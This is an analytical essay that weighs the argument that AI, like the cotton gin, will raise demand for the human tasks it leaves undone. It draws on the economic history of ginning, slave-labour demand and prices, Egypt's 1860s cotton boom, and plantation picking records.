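# Does the hand-picked cotton harvest predict where AI will raise demand for human work?

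## The comparison between the cotton harvest and AI

The cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. The American inventor Eli Whitney built an improved gin in 1793 and patented it in 1794. *The Disaster of Innovation*, a historian's short answer to a question about the gin and slavery, reports that a worker needed hours to clean one pound of fibre by hand, while the gin could clean more than 50 pounds in a day. Plantations came to need many more workers after the gin, because it made cotton profitable on land where planters had not grown it before, and no machine could pick the crop. Planters forced enslaved people to pick it by hand.

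Several writers have compared this history with artificial intelligence (AI), which also automates some steps of a job and leaves others to people. A few of them conclude that demand for the human steps will grow, as demand for picking did. How far cotton supports that conclusion depends on how the crop was grown and on what "demand" means when the workers are property.

### The steps of a cotton crop

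Cotton kept workers busy nearly all year. On new land they first felled forest and dug drainage ditches. The ordinary working year began in January, when they cleared the remains of the last crop, according to *Cotton along the Mississippi*, from In Time and Place. They sowed in March and April, in rows three to five feet apart, according to the textbook chapter *Cotton is King*. Months of hoeing followed. HarpWeek's *Scenes On A Cotton Plantation*, a description from the magazine *Harper's Weekly*, describes how workers "scraped" the rows, chopping out surplus seedlings to leave plants about two feet apart, and kept the grass down.

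About 100 days after sowing, the cotton plant's hard seed cases, called bolls, split open. Each boll holds 20 to 40 seeds with fibres attached, according to Hussein Gharakhani (2024), writing for Mississippi State University. Picking began in late August, could last into January, and took every man, woman and child on the plantation. They picked *seed cotton*, the fibre with its seeds still in it. The gin removed the seeds and left *lint*, the clean fibre, which is about a third of the seed cotton's weight. Workers then packed the lint into bales for the spinning mills.

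| Step | 1800 | 1900 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | Hand tools and animals | Mules and ploughs | Tractor |
| Sowing | Hand | Hand or mule-drawn planter | Tractor-drawn planter |
| Thinning and weeding | Hoe and plough | Hoe and plough | Mostly herbicides and tractors |
| Picking | Hand | Hand | Machine |
| Ginning | Machine, turned by people, animals or water | Machine, mostly steam-driven | Powered machine |
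| Baling | Hand packing | Mechanical press | Powered press |

Popular versions of the story mention only two rows of this table, ginning and picking. The historian Edward Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, complains that schoolbooks drop the subject once the gin has removed the processing bottleneck, although everything else, from clearing the land to delivering the bale at the steamboat landing, was hand labour. Virginia Postrel (2018), in *Lessons From a Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*, points out that a farm that needed people to hoe weeds and thin the crop in summer had little reason to replace them at harvest, and that chemicals eventually removed the need for hoeing. So picking was one of at least two large steps that stayed manual, and the same people did both.

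### Terms

A *task* is one step in producing something, such as picking or ginning cotton, that a producer can give to a person or a machine. A *job* is a set of tasks. A field hand's job, for example, could include sowing in April, hoeing in June and picking in October. *Partial automation* means that machines have taken over some of the tasks behind a product while people still do the rest. For example, a plantation with a gin but no picking machine was partly automated.

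Tasks are *complements* when production needs them together, so more or better work on one raises the value of work on another. A sack of seed cotton was worth more to a planter who could clean it cheaply. A *bottleneck task* is the one whose capacity limits how much a producer can make, however cheap the other tasks become. If a plantation's gin could clean more cotton than its people could pick before the winter, picking was the bottleneck, and a faster gin would not have increased the crop.

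*Labour demand* is the amount of human work that buyers want at a given price. Labour demand in cotton rose if planters wanted more pickers than before at the same cost per picker. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If mills bought 2% more lint for each 1% fall in its price, the elasticity of demand for lint was 2.

### The inference

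With these terms the argument from cotton to AI comes out as five statements.

1. A machine made one step of cotton production cheap.
2. Cotton output grew because of it.
3. Picking, which no machine could do, needed more hands as output grew.
4. AI is making some steps of many kinds of work cheap, while people still do the other steps.
5. Therefore demand will rise for the steps that AI cannot do.

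The second statement is less secure than it looks. Cotton output certainly grew. *Power and Progress* (Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, 2023), a history of who gained from new technology, puts the South's output at 1.5 million pounds in 1790, 36.5 million in 1800 and 167.5 million in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the gin with opening the interior to upland cotton, which grew well away from the coast but held its seeds too tightly for existing gins. But *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, found that production was already climbing fast before 1793 and stayed on a similar path afterwards. Planters already had roller gins, many of them worked by foot, and British mills' demand for cotton was already growing. AI Impacts tentatively estimates, from records it considers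 unreliable, that Whitney's gin raised the pounds cleaned per person per day by as much as 10 to 25 years of ordinary progress would have.

This weakens the claim that the gin started the boom. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the gin sustained it. If growth had been about to stall for lack of a way to clean upland cotton, and the gin prevented that, output would also have stayed on its old path. Either way, a simple before-and-after comparison counts growth that was already partly under way as an effect of the gin.

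Few people dispute the fourth statement. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. But the conclusion also requires two conditions that the list leaves out. Buyers must want much more of the product once it is cheaper, and machines must remain unable to do the remaining step for long enough to matter. Partial automation by itself doesn't guarantee either condition, but cotton met both. Mills bought the growing crop, and people kept picking it by hand for about a century and a half.

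### Who has made the comparison

College Recruiter's *The cotton gin is quite like AI* (2023), a post on a recruitment site, states the inference most plainly: the gin "inadvertently increased labor demand", and AI "may well do the same". The post gives three reasons. Only the last matches the cotton mechanism, because it is that AI could make existing industries grow and so create more of the work that people still do in them. Another is that AI will create new occupations such as AI trainer, whereas cotton picking was an old task that grew. The remaining reason, that AI will go on needing human supervision, shows that some work will be left for people, but the inference requires the amount of that work to increase.

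Most of the other writers who use the gin draw a different lesson from it. Dylan Matthews, in *Rust and Boll*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, mentions in passing that Whitney's machine raised demand for hand picking, then turns to the machine that ended hand picking. John and Mack Rust, two socialist brothers, demonstrated a cotton picker in 1931 and planned to spend its profits on the workers it displaced. Their company went bankrupt, and larger firms with no such plans sold most of the machines. Matthews sees this as a warning to the AI company Anthropic that a firm has to win commercially before it can share anything, and may have to give up its principles to win. He makes no forecast about labour demand, so his essay supports only the historical half of the inference. Postrel also writes about the picking machine, and concludes that automation arrives slowly, frees people from brutal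 work and leaves the least adaptable behind.

For some writers, the rise in demand was itself the harm. *“Cotton Gin” AI Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the gin spared people the work of cleaning cotton, as a well-meaning person in 1793 might have wished, but did damage through the extra cotton growing that followed. It concludes that estimates of how much AI will improve life should allow for the possibility that it will make life worse. In *AI and the Cotton Gin*, a column in the New Zealand student magazine *Salient*, Kaleb Evans-Lao (2026) does find that AI has raised demand for people to sort and label training data, but he describes that work as badly paid and sometimes traumatic, and asks who benefits. Glen Guyton's blog post *Is AI the New Cotton Gin?* argues that counting jobs gained and lost is too narrow a way to assess technologies that reorganise a society.

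Acemoglu and Johnson use the gin to argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better machines sooner or later raise workers' wages. The prologue of *Power and Progress* lists the gin among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity. In a later passage headed "The Savage Gin", they write that demand for labour did rise, but that under coercion it led to harsher treatment instead of higher wages. They therefore accept the first three statements of the inference but deny that workers can take any comfort from them.

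A closely related argument uses coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased total coal consumption, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, expects AI to raise demand for labour in the same way. In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, Cal Newport describes the argument for software: if one programmer can do the work of five, software becomes cheaper, and customers may order so much more of it that programmers stay in demand.

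The two arguments are easy to confuse, but the coal argument depends on a stronger condition. Use of the input that has become more productive must grow, so sales have to rise faster than the labour in each unit shrinks. The gin did not make picking any faster, so each extra pound of lint took as much picking as the last, and any growth in output meant more picking.

### Three meanings of "demand rose"

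Higher demand for human work can mean that people spend more hours on the remaining task, that the whole industry uses more hours even after subtracting those the machine saved, or that workers earn more. Rough arithmetic shows how much the first two can differ. Matthews estimates that a hand picker gathered about 100 pounds of seed cotton a day and that a 500-pound bale required 1,500 pounds, so picking took 15 worker-days per bale. Evans-Lao says one worker cleaned about a pound a day by hand, while two workers with a gin cleaned 50. At those rates, cleaning a bale took 500 worker-days before the gin and 20 after it.

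The labor needed to pick and clean a bale therefore fell from 515 worker-days to 35, so output had to grow almost fifteenfold for total hours to rise. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, output grew about twenty-four-fold between 1790 and 1800. Picking hours would have grown by the same factor, but total hours for both tasks by only about two thirds. The inputs are crude. The picking rate is from the early twentieth century, and pickers in 1800 were slower. Many planters also had foot-worked gins rather than cleaning by hand. Correcting for either would lower the output growth needed for total hours to rise, so the direction of the result is fairly safe, though its size is uncertain.

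The same calculations give reason for caution about *AI exposure*, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Before the gin, cleaning took 97% of the time spent on picking and cleaning cotton. An analyst in 1793 would have called this work almost wholly exposed, yet the industry went on to use more labour. In an industry whose output only tripled after such a machine, picking work would also have tripled, but total work would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level.

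The cotton harvest doesn't support a prediction that AI will raise pay, because demand for labour here meant demand to own people. Planters who wanted more cotton picked bought men, women and children, and cotton profits pushed up their price, as Who Built America?'s *The Consolidation of Slavery in the South, 1790–1836* records. That money went to the sellers. The people sold received no wage, could not refuse the work, and could not leave for a better employer, which is how scarce labour usually becomes well paid. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an enslaved man's account of what happened to field workers when the English cotton price rose: "they are harder driven, and the whip is kept more constantly going."

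Free workers can bargain and quit, so greater demand may well raise their pay, though it did not raise an enslaved picker's. Only cases involving free workers could show whether it does. Acemoglu and Johnson, writing with the economist David Autor, call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable", a definition quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026). The gin made a picker's labour more valuable without adding to the picker's skill, and the owner kept the added value.

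### What would count for and against

A case would support the inference if a machine took over one task and made the product cheaper, sales then grew faster than they had been growing already, and hours on the remaining human tasks rose with sales. The cotton figures before 1793 show why sales growth must be compared with the earlier trend. The evidence would be stronger if there were no such rise in similar trades without the machine, since a general boom raises hours everywhere.

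Several findings would count against the inference. Sales might barely move when the price falls, because buyers already have as much of the product as they want. Sales might also grow while hours on the remaining task shrink, because the machine's next version does that task too. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote. He wrote that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. If hours rose for three years and then fell back, the inference would be partly right, but of limited use to somebody choosing a career.

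New kinds of work, such as labelling data, are evidence about whether AI creates jobs, but they are weak evidence that demand rises for the existing tasks AI doesn't do. Findings about hours also don't show what happens to wages. If people in a trade worked more hours on the remaining task for the same pay or less, that would support the fifth statement but still disappoint most people who repeat it.

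## The cotton gin and the demand for enslaved labour, 1793–1860

Whitney's gin pulled fibre off cotton seeds the way fingers do. Fine wire hooks stuck out from a drum that turned against a sieve. The hooks pulled the lint through, the sieve held back the seeds, and a brush turning four times as fast as the drum swept the lint off the hooks, according to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Inventor*. Whitney had planned to use small circular saws instead of hooks but could not get them. Other makers soon fitted saws, and these machines became known as saw gins.

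Planters already had other machines for cleaning cotton. How much Whitney's gin changed depends on which of them it replaced.

### What the gin replaced

The older machines were roller gins, which pulled the fibre between two thin rollers and left the seed behind. In the Indian *churka*, a worker turned the rollers by hand. The foot gin had a treadle, which left both hands free to feed in cotton. In the barrel gin, animals or water drove the rollers, but people still fed in the cotton. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 also had a mechanical feeder, with metal teeth that lifted the cotton into the rollers.

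Most of the output figures below come from *What is Roller Cotton Ginning* (Bennett, 2009), which reposts an older history by an engineer at the US Department of Agriculture. The figure for cleaning by hand is from *Eli Whitney Patents Cotton Gin* (Handy, 2020), which reprints part of an 1896 government bulletin.

| Method | Lint per machine per day | Lint per person per day | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
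| Fingers | none used | About 1 lb | Handy reports 4 lb a week, on top of field work |
| Hand churka | 5 lb | 2.5–5 lb | Some models needed two people |
| Foot gin | 25–30 lb | 25–30 lb | One inventor's model reportedly reached 70 lb |
| Barrel gin with five pairs of rollers | About 135 lb | About 27 lb | Assumes one person feeding each pair |
| Eve's gin | 250–300 lb | Unknown | A planter's recollection from 1844 |
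| Whitney's gin, turned by hand | 50 lb | 25–50 lb | A second person may have turned the crank |
| Saw gin, turned by animals or water | 600–900 lb | Probably under 400 lb | Includes later, improved machines |

These numbers are rough, and most such claims are second-hand or third-hand, as AI Impacts notes. The figure for Eve's gin is what its inventor guaranteed buyers in fine weather and with good attendants.

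The gain Whitney claimed for his gin depends on which earlier device he compared it with. In September 1793 he told his father that one man with the new gin could clean ten times as much cotton as by any earlier method (*Correspondence of Eli Whitney*). Two months later he wrote to Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, that a worker's set task on the hand-turned gin was 50 pounds a day, according to History Weblog's *Struggle to Patent the Cotton Gin* (2020). A tenth of that is five pounds, the daily output of a hand churka. A foot gin cleaned at least half as much as Whitney's hand-turned machine.

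The same problem affects his boldest claim. In his *Cotton gin petition* of June 1793, Whitney stated that two people using horses or water power could clean as much cotton as a hundred people with the gins then common. If those were churkas, each person on the new gin cleaned 250 pounds a day, which is believable. Elsewhere Whitney assumed foot gins that each cleaned 25 pounds a day, which would mean 1,250 pounds per person on the new gin. AI Impacts rejects that figure because estimates for the improved saw gins that followed are below 400 pounds.

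The choice of comparison also changes the earlier arithmetic for a 500-pound bale, which took 15 worker-days to pick and 500 to clean by hand. A foot gin cut the cleaning to 20 worker-days, and a powered saw gin, at 300 pounds per person a day, cut it to about two. A planter who replaced foot gins with a powered saw gin therefore cut the total for picking and cleaning from 35 worker-days per bale to 17. Total hours would rise if his crop more than doubled, whereas a planter who had cleaned by hand would have needed a crop about thirty times as large.

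Foot gins also took skill to operate. The historian Angela Lakwete, quoted by AI Impacts, writes that good foot ginners were "the most valuable men a planter owned or hired". Eve's gin let planters move these men to growing cotton and have ordinary workers do the ginning. This shift of labour within one plantation illustrates the mechanism behind the comparison with AI.

### Cotton output and the price of people

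*Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) gives the growth rates for the decades that followed. "Real" prices are adjusted for inflation. The last column shows each rate compounded over its period.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton output | 1800–1860 | 6.6% | About 46 times as much |
| Real price of cotton | 1800–1860 | −0.5% | About a quarter lower |
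| Enslaved population | 1804–1860 | 2.4% | Nearly four times as many |
| Real price of a prime-age enslaved man | 1804–1860 | 1.9% | Nearly three times as high |

The last two rows are the evidence that demand for enslaved labour rose. The number of enslaved people and their price both increased. If the number had grown and nothing else had changed, the price would have fallen, so buyers must have wanted more people at any given price.

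Demand at a given price grows at roughly the growth rate of the quantity plus the growth rate of the price multiplied by the price elasticity of demand. The enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year and the price of enslaved people by 1.9%, so demand grew by 4.3% a year if the elasticity was 1 and by about 3.4% if it was 0.5. At any elasticity above zero, demand grew faster than the population.

Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. After that, the enslaved population grew almost entirely through births, and planters could no longer respond to higher prices by bringing in more people from Africa. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, adds that the South also failed to attract free migrants, so its labour supply responded little to price. The ban made the price rise more steeply, but it could not have kept the price rising for half a century on its own, because the enslaved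 population continued to grow quickly.

Buyers paid for many years of future work, so cheaper credit or optimism about cotton could raise the price of an enslaved person even if planters needed no more work done that year. These factors could explain a boom of a few years, but they are a poor explanation for a rise that lasted more than fifty.

The figures also show that the rise came from cotton. Olmstead and Rhode find that cotton output grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than the enslaved farm workforce in the counties that grew cotton commercially. That workforce must therefore have grown by about 4.2% a year, much faster than the enslaved population as a whole. Births alone could not produce such a difference. Owners were moving people into cotton from other crops and places, and cotton was spreading into new counties. The remaining 2.4 points of output growth came from higher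 output per worker, mainly because each person picked more in a day.

### Whether the gin was the cause

In the standard account, the gin started the growth in demand for enslaved labour by making upland cotton profitable. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, calls Whitney's machine the first to clean this short-staple, or short-fibred, cotton. Long-staple cotton was easy to clean but grew only along the coast.

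Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) is the main challenge to this story. One reviewer of the book, who taught American history, found the same standard account in all five textbooks on the office shelf and admitted repeating it in many lectures. Lakwete argues that the British textile industry had grown for more than two centuries using cotton from roller gins, and that American planters used foot gins for both short- and long-staple cotton. She concludes from improvements such as the foot gin and Eve's gin that ginning was not the bottleneck that heroic accounts describe. *The Edelstein Prize*, the citation for an award her book won in 2004, reports this conclusion and adds that Whitney's gin did stimulate the market for short-staple cotton.

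The disagreement is partly about whether a roller gin could clean short-staple cotton at all. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cotton Gins* calls the churka, a type of roller gin, useless for short-staple cotton. Olmstead and Rhode take a middle position, crediting Whitney with a gin that could remove the clinging seeds economically. This is probably the best reading. Planters could clean short-staple cotton with rollers, but at a cost that limited how much of it was worth growing.

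#### The trend before 1793

The yearly figures in Handy's bulletin fit AI Impacts' finding that cotton output was already growing quickly before the gin, although the early figures are tiny. Liverpool received 900 pounds of American cotton in 1786, less than two modern bales, and 189,500 pounds in 1791. A few planters trying a new crop could have produced this two-hundredfold increase.

American cotton exports rose from 487,600 pounds in 1793 to 1.6 million in 1794. Whitney did not finish his full-size working model until February 1794, according to PBS's *Eli Whitney's cotton gin*, and Handy dates the first water-powered saw gin to 1795. Exports therefore more than tripled in a year when Whitney's machine could have cleaned only a little of the crop, which is good evidence for Lakwete's side.

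But total output can grow steadily even as the growth shifts from one crop to another. *The Cotton Revolution*, a chapter of The American Yawp, puts the 1793 crop at about five million pounds, almost all of it long-staple cotton from South Carolina's Sea Islands. In 1800 South Carolina sent 6.5 million pounds of long-staple cotton to market, while Acemoglu and Johnson put the whole Southern crop that year at 36.5 million. Georgia grew some long-staple cotton too, and the figures come from different sources, but most of the growth between 1793 and 1800 must have been in short-staple cotton. The coast had little room for more long-staple planting, so without a cheap way to clean the short-staple cotton grown inland, growth would probably have slowed.

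#### How far foot gins could have gone

A rough calculation suggests that the saw gin mattered more by the 1850s than in 1800. At 25 pounds a day and 250 working days a year, fewer than 6,000 foot ginners could have cleaned the entire crop of 1800. The country already held about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790, so planters could have found that many ginners, although training them would have taken time. Blackburn's *White Gold, Black Labour* reports that the crop had passed two billion pounds by the 1850s. Cleaning that much would have taken about 320,000 foot ginners, or about 27,000 people using powered saw gins at 300 pounds each per day.

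These totals assume that foot gins cleaned short-staple cotton as fast as long-staple. If they were slower, the saw gin mattered sooner. Either way, the saw gin was useful in the early boom and nearly necessary in the later one. By 1860 about 2.5 million enslaved people, including children and the old, lived in the cotton regions, according to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*. Using 320,000 of them to clean cotton would have left far fewer to grow and pick it.

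AI Impacts' estimate that Whitney's gin was worth 10 to 25 years of ordinary progress is based on a comparison with the best earlier machine, Eve's gin. In its data, the output of the best gins had been growing by about 4% a year, so a jump of that size multiplies output per person by roughly 1.5 to 2.7. Few planters had Eve's gin, because it was expensive and hard to keep working. The effect on the crop depends on what most planters used, which was the foot gin, and for them the change to a powered saw gin was closer to tenfold.

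Planters' adoption of the machine suggests that it had a large advantage, though not in every case. Mechanics copied it so quickly that by 1800 almost every plantation in Mississippi had one, according to a history that AI Impacts quotes. But saw gins damaged the fibre, British mills often preferred roller-ginned cotton, and some planters still used foot gins in the 1860s.

#### Spinning mills, new land and forced migration

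Even if the gin was necessary, it cannot by itself explain sixty years of growth. Cheaper cleaning lowers the cost of cotton once, so output rises to a new level and stays there unless something else keeps growing.

British demand for cotton was growing because machines had made spinning much cheaper. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton output grew by 6.6% a year while the real price fell by 0.5% a year. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would have been about 13, which is implausibly high. With an elasticity of 2, the falling price explains about one percentage point of the 6.6, so mills must have wanted far more cotton at any given price.

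This calculation starts in 1800, so it misses the first fall in costs after 1793. It also doesn't show what the price would have been without the gin. With demand growing so fast and no cheap way to clean cotton, the price might have risen steeply, and mills would have bought less. The calculation still bears on the second statement of the inference, that output grew because one step became cheap. Most of the growth in cotton sales came from changes in the buyers' industry, and the gin allowed planters to meet the growing demand.

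Land was just as important. Blackburn reports that 67% of the cotton crop in the 1850s grew on land that was not part of the United States in 1800. Much of the cotton belt had belonged to Native nations. In the 1830s the US government expelled the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Muscogee and Seminole peoples from the South-East. According to the Eli Whitney Museum, at least 60,000 people were forced west and more than 8,000 died on the way.

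Planters on the new land bought enslaved people from owners in the older states, often separating families. Without this domestic trade, planters could have drawn only on the local population for labour, and cotton could not have moved west as fast as it did.

The gin was one of several things the boom needed, and there is no sensible way to assign each cause a percentage share of the boom. More spinning without a cheaper way to clean short-staple cotton would have raised its price, and a better gin without new land would have left planters with little more cotton to clean.

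### Whether slavery was declining before the gin

Some versions of the standard account go further and claim that slavery was dying out until the gin revived it. This is partly true. The north-eastern states abolished slavery after the American Revolution, as Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States* notes. In the South, tobacco and indigo were declining.

But the decline in those crops does not show that slavery was declining. Wright calls slavery a "pre-existing condition" of the South, meaning that the early cotton growers used enslaved labour because they already owned people and were looking for a profitable replacement for their old crops. They were looking for new uses for the people they held, not preparing to free them. Demand was not weakening elsewhere either. Blackburn notes that nearly half of the 12 million Africans shipped to the Americas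 arrived after 1780.

Owners were already looking for profitable ways to use enslaved labour, and the gin gave them a better one. So the gin probably did not save slavery from an imminent end. It is harder to know whether slavery would have weakened over several more decades without cotton, since low profits might have made abolition easier in some southern states too.

Wright also argues that cotton did not need slavery. Sugar required expensive equipment and large estates, but a family could grow cotton efficiently on a small farm. After the Civil War, white farmers in the hills of the South-East became the largest source of new cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its pre-war level. In *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, Wright (2022) doubts that the South grew more cotton under slavery than free family farmers would have grown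 on the same land. If he is right, the gin and the mills created a demand for workers, and the South met it with enslaved people because of its laws and earlier investment.

### Egypt in the 1860s

The American Civil War of 1861–1865 cut off most of the world's cotton supply. The price jumped, and Egypt quadrupled its cotton production and exports by 1865. In *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, Saleh (2024) studied how this boom affected Egyptian workers, using samples of about 80,000 people from each of the 1848 and 1868 censuses.

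Slavery on Egyptian farms had been rare. Between the two censuses, the rural enslaved population rose from 39,762 to 144,592. Imports from the Sudan and neighbouring regions reached about 27,500 people a year during the boom, up from about 5,000 before it.

Saleh then compared 25 districts and found that the increase was largest where cotton grew well, as one would expect if cotton caused it. The number of enslaved people per household rose by 0.19 more in districts with high cotton yields than in districts with low yields. The average in 1848 had been 0.05. Most of the buyers were village headmen, who farmed medium-sized holdings. The country's political elite could instead use soldiers to force local villagers to work on its estates. Saleh finds that this kind of coercion also grew, but the result is less certain because his data include few large estates.

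The main weakness is that only one census came before the boom, so Saleh cannot directly check whether the districts were already diverging. He instead uses the ages of enslaved people to estimate when owners bought them, and finds no sign of earlier divergence.

Whitney's gin probably does not explain the Egyptian boom. Egypt grew long-staple cotton, which saw gins like Whitney's clean poorly. Growers outside the United States were adopting a faster roller gin, patented by Fones McCarthy in 1840, which may have helped Egyptian farmers to expand. But a gradual improvement in ginning would not explain why slave buying surged when the American Civil War raised the price of cotton. The higher price was apparently enough to raise demand for coerced labour. This makes it more likely that the growth of British spinning would have raised demand for enslaved workers in the American South even with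 a less effective gin, as long as planters had some affordable way to clean their cotton.

Comparing the two countries also shows the effect of the American import ban. In Egypt, where farmers could buy people from abroad, higher demand brought in many more captives. In the United States, the ban meant that higher demand mainly raised the price of people already enslaved there.

### Who received the gains

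Whitney assured his father that the gin would save labour "without throwing any class of People out of business". He was right that planters would find other work for the enslaved people who had cleaned cotton, but those people gained nothing from the demand for their labour.

A simplified formula shows how rising demand for cotton raised the price of enslaved people. Suppose an enslaved worker produces goods worth *v* a year and costs *k* a year to feed and house. If we ignore old age and death, a buyer who expects a yearly return of *r* will pay about (*v* − *k*) / *r* for that person. If *v* is $120, *k* is $40 and *r* is 10%, the price is $800. If higher demand for cotton then lifts *v* to $160, the price rises to $1,200, and the owner need not raise *k*. A free worker could have asked for some of the extra $40 as wages, because other employers would have been willing to pay it. An enslaved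 worker could not change employer, so the owner kept all of it.

The enslaved population nearly quadrupled between 1804 and 1860, while the real price of a prime-age man nearly tripled. If the prices of other enslaved people rose at the same rate, the total value that owners placed on the people they held rose about elevenfold. Children born to enslaved mothers belonged to the mother's owner, so the growth of enslaved families added to owners' wealth.

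Slaveholders who owned people before demand rose gained the most, including those in the older states who grew little cotton and sold people to the South-West. A planter who bought an enslaved worker in 1850 gained less, because the price already included the profits the seller expected cotton to bring. British and American mills also gained, because raw cotton became cheaper as they bought more of it.

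The average daily wage of free farm workers in Egypt rose from 0.72 piasters in 1840–41 to 1.85 in 1873. Part of that rise may be inflation, and Saleh attributes part of it to forced recruitment by the elite, which left fewer workers for other farmers to hire. The increase is therefore weak evidence that a boom in demand raises free workers' pay.

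## Hand picking as the limit on the cotton crop

A gin could clean only the cotton that people had picked, and a plantation's workers could grow much more cotton than they could pick. Olmstead and Rhode call picking "the key binding constraint" on cotton production. By their rough estimate, a worker in the early nineteenth century could pick only half as many acres as he or she could plant and tend.

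Sixty years later a typical picker gathered about four times as much in a day, still by hand. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about AI from cotton, because a crop of the same size then needed about a quarter as many pickers.

### The harvest season

Cotton bolls open over several months, from the bottom of the plant upwards, so pickers had to go over the same rows repeatedly. The work took more dexterity than strength. Baptist follows Charles Ball, whom a slave trader marched from Maryland to South Carolina in 1805. On his first day of picking, Ball gathered 38 pounds, while most of the men around him gathered 50 to 60. He concluded that nobody who first saw a cotton field at 25 would ever become a "crack picker".

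Olmstead and Rhode (2020), in *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, use daily plantation records to trace picking rates over the season. Between 1840 and 1862, people picked fastest around 21 September and stayed within 10% of that rate from 24 August to 26 October. After that, fewer bolls were open, frost delayed the morning start and the days grew shorter. At Natchez, Mississippi, 22 December has three hours less daylight than 22 August.

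A planter could extend the harvest, but each extra week brought in less. On the Oakland plantation in Louisiana, people were still picking the 1819 crop in April 1820. They averaged 44 pounds a day that winter and spring, compared with about 71 in the plantation's earlier records. Late picking also took time from the next crop, because field clearing began in January.

Planters therefore fitted the rest of the year around the harvest. They used the slack months for corn, peas, livestock and clearing new land, and in autumn even many house workers picked cotton. Few free migrants were available to hire for the harvest alone, so a planter's harvest depended largely on how many people he held all year.

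### A labour budget for one picker

The budget below estimates how many acres one person could harvest at the start and end of the period. The daily rates are Olmstead and Rhode's averages. The 86-day picking season is from the Stirling plantation in Louisiana in 1847. The yield of 500 pounds an acre in 1801 is an assumption. The rise to 800 pounds by the end of the period fits the economic historian Franklee Whartenby's estimate that yields grew by 46% to 78% between 1800 and 1840.

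| One person's season | 1801 | 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed cotton per day | 28 lb | 114 lb |
| Picking days | 86 | 86 |
| Seed cotton per season | 2,400 lb | 9,800 lb |
| Seed cotton per acre | 500 lb | 800 lb |
| Acres one person could pick | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Acres one person could plant and tend | About 10 | At least 10 |
| Lint per season | 600 lb | 2,900 lb |

The figure of ten acres for planting and tending comes from the estimate that a person could pick only half the cotton they could tend. In the last row, lint is assumed to be 25% of the weight of seed cotton in 1801 and 30% in 1862, in line with plantation records.

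In 1801 a planter with 20 workers could tend about 200 acres of cotton but pick only 96. If he planted all 200, about half the crop would be left in the field, so it made more sense to plant about 100 and use the spare months to grow corn or clear land. Picking 10% faster would have raised his cotton crop by 10%, while a better hoe would have added almost nothing to it.

Picking probably still limited the crop on many plantations in 1862, though by a smaller margin than in 1801. One person could by then pick more than ten acres, which might have made weeding the bottleneck, but weeding was also getting faster. From the 1840s planters adopted scrapers, which let a worker weed about two-thirds more land a day than a hoe did, and seeding machines were common by the 1850s. If these tools raised the area one person could tend to 15 acres, picking was still the limit.

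### The picking records

Many planters weighed the cotton each person picked every evening and wrote the weight in a book. Olmstead and Rhode collected these records from 142 plantations. Their dataset covers 509 annual plantation harvests and contains about 704,800 daily entries for some 6,200 enslaved people between 1801 and 1862.

They averaged the entries for each crop year and fitted a trend. For short-staple upland cotton, the daily average rose about fourfold, from 28.1 pounds in 1801 to 114.2 in 1862, or 2.3% a year.

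The early part of the trend depends on few records. Only 31 crop years are from before 1820, compared with 214 from the 1850s, and 200 of the total are from Mississippi. Some of the fourfold rise therefore reflects a shift in the sample towards places where people picked faster. After adjusting for region, crew size, the share of men and the time of season, the two economists find a rise of about 3.2-fold. This is still too large to be explained by which books survived. Three-quarters of the plantations in the 1850s and early 1860s had a higher average than the best plantation before 1820.

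Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, estimate separate trends for the Old South (the Atlantic states) and the New South further west. The table gives pounds of seed cotton per person per day.

| Region | 1811 | 1840 | 1861 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old South | 39 | 61 | 83 |
| New South | 42 | 111 | 126 |

Pickers in the Old South and the New South started almost level. Those in the New South moved far ahead in the 1820s and 1830s, then improved more slowly, while those in the Old South improved at a steadier pace. When Olmstead and Rhode weight the regions by their cotton output, the average picking rate for the whole South grows by 2.0% a year, reaching 3.3 times its starting level after 60 years.

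### Seeds or violence

Neither better-organised crews nor better land explains much of the increase in picking speed. People picked individually, and Olmstead and Rhode (2013), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, reject some historians' comparison of the gang system, in which groups of field hands worked in step, to an assembly line. Cotton did move to better land in the New South, where picking rates were higher, but rates also rose by about 1.9% a year on the same plantations.

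Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase in picking rates to new varieties of cotton. Around 1800 many upland planters grew Green Seed cotton, which was hard to pick. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought back seed from Mexico City, and his neighbours and later breeders crossed it with local plants. The Mexican types had large bolls that opened wide, so the fibre hung out and came away easily. They spread first in the lower Mississippi Valley in the 1820s and 1830s, when picking rates there rose fastest.

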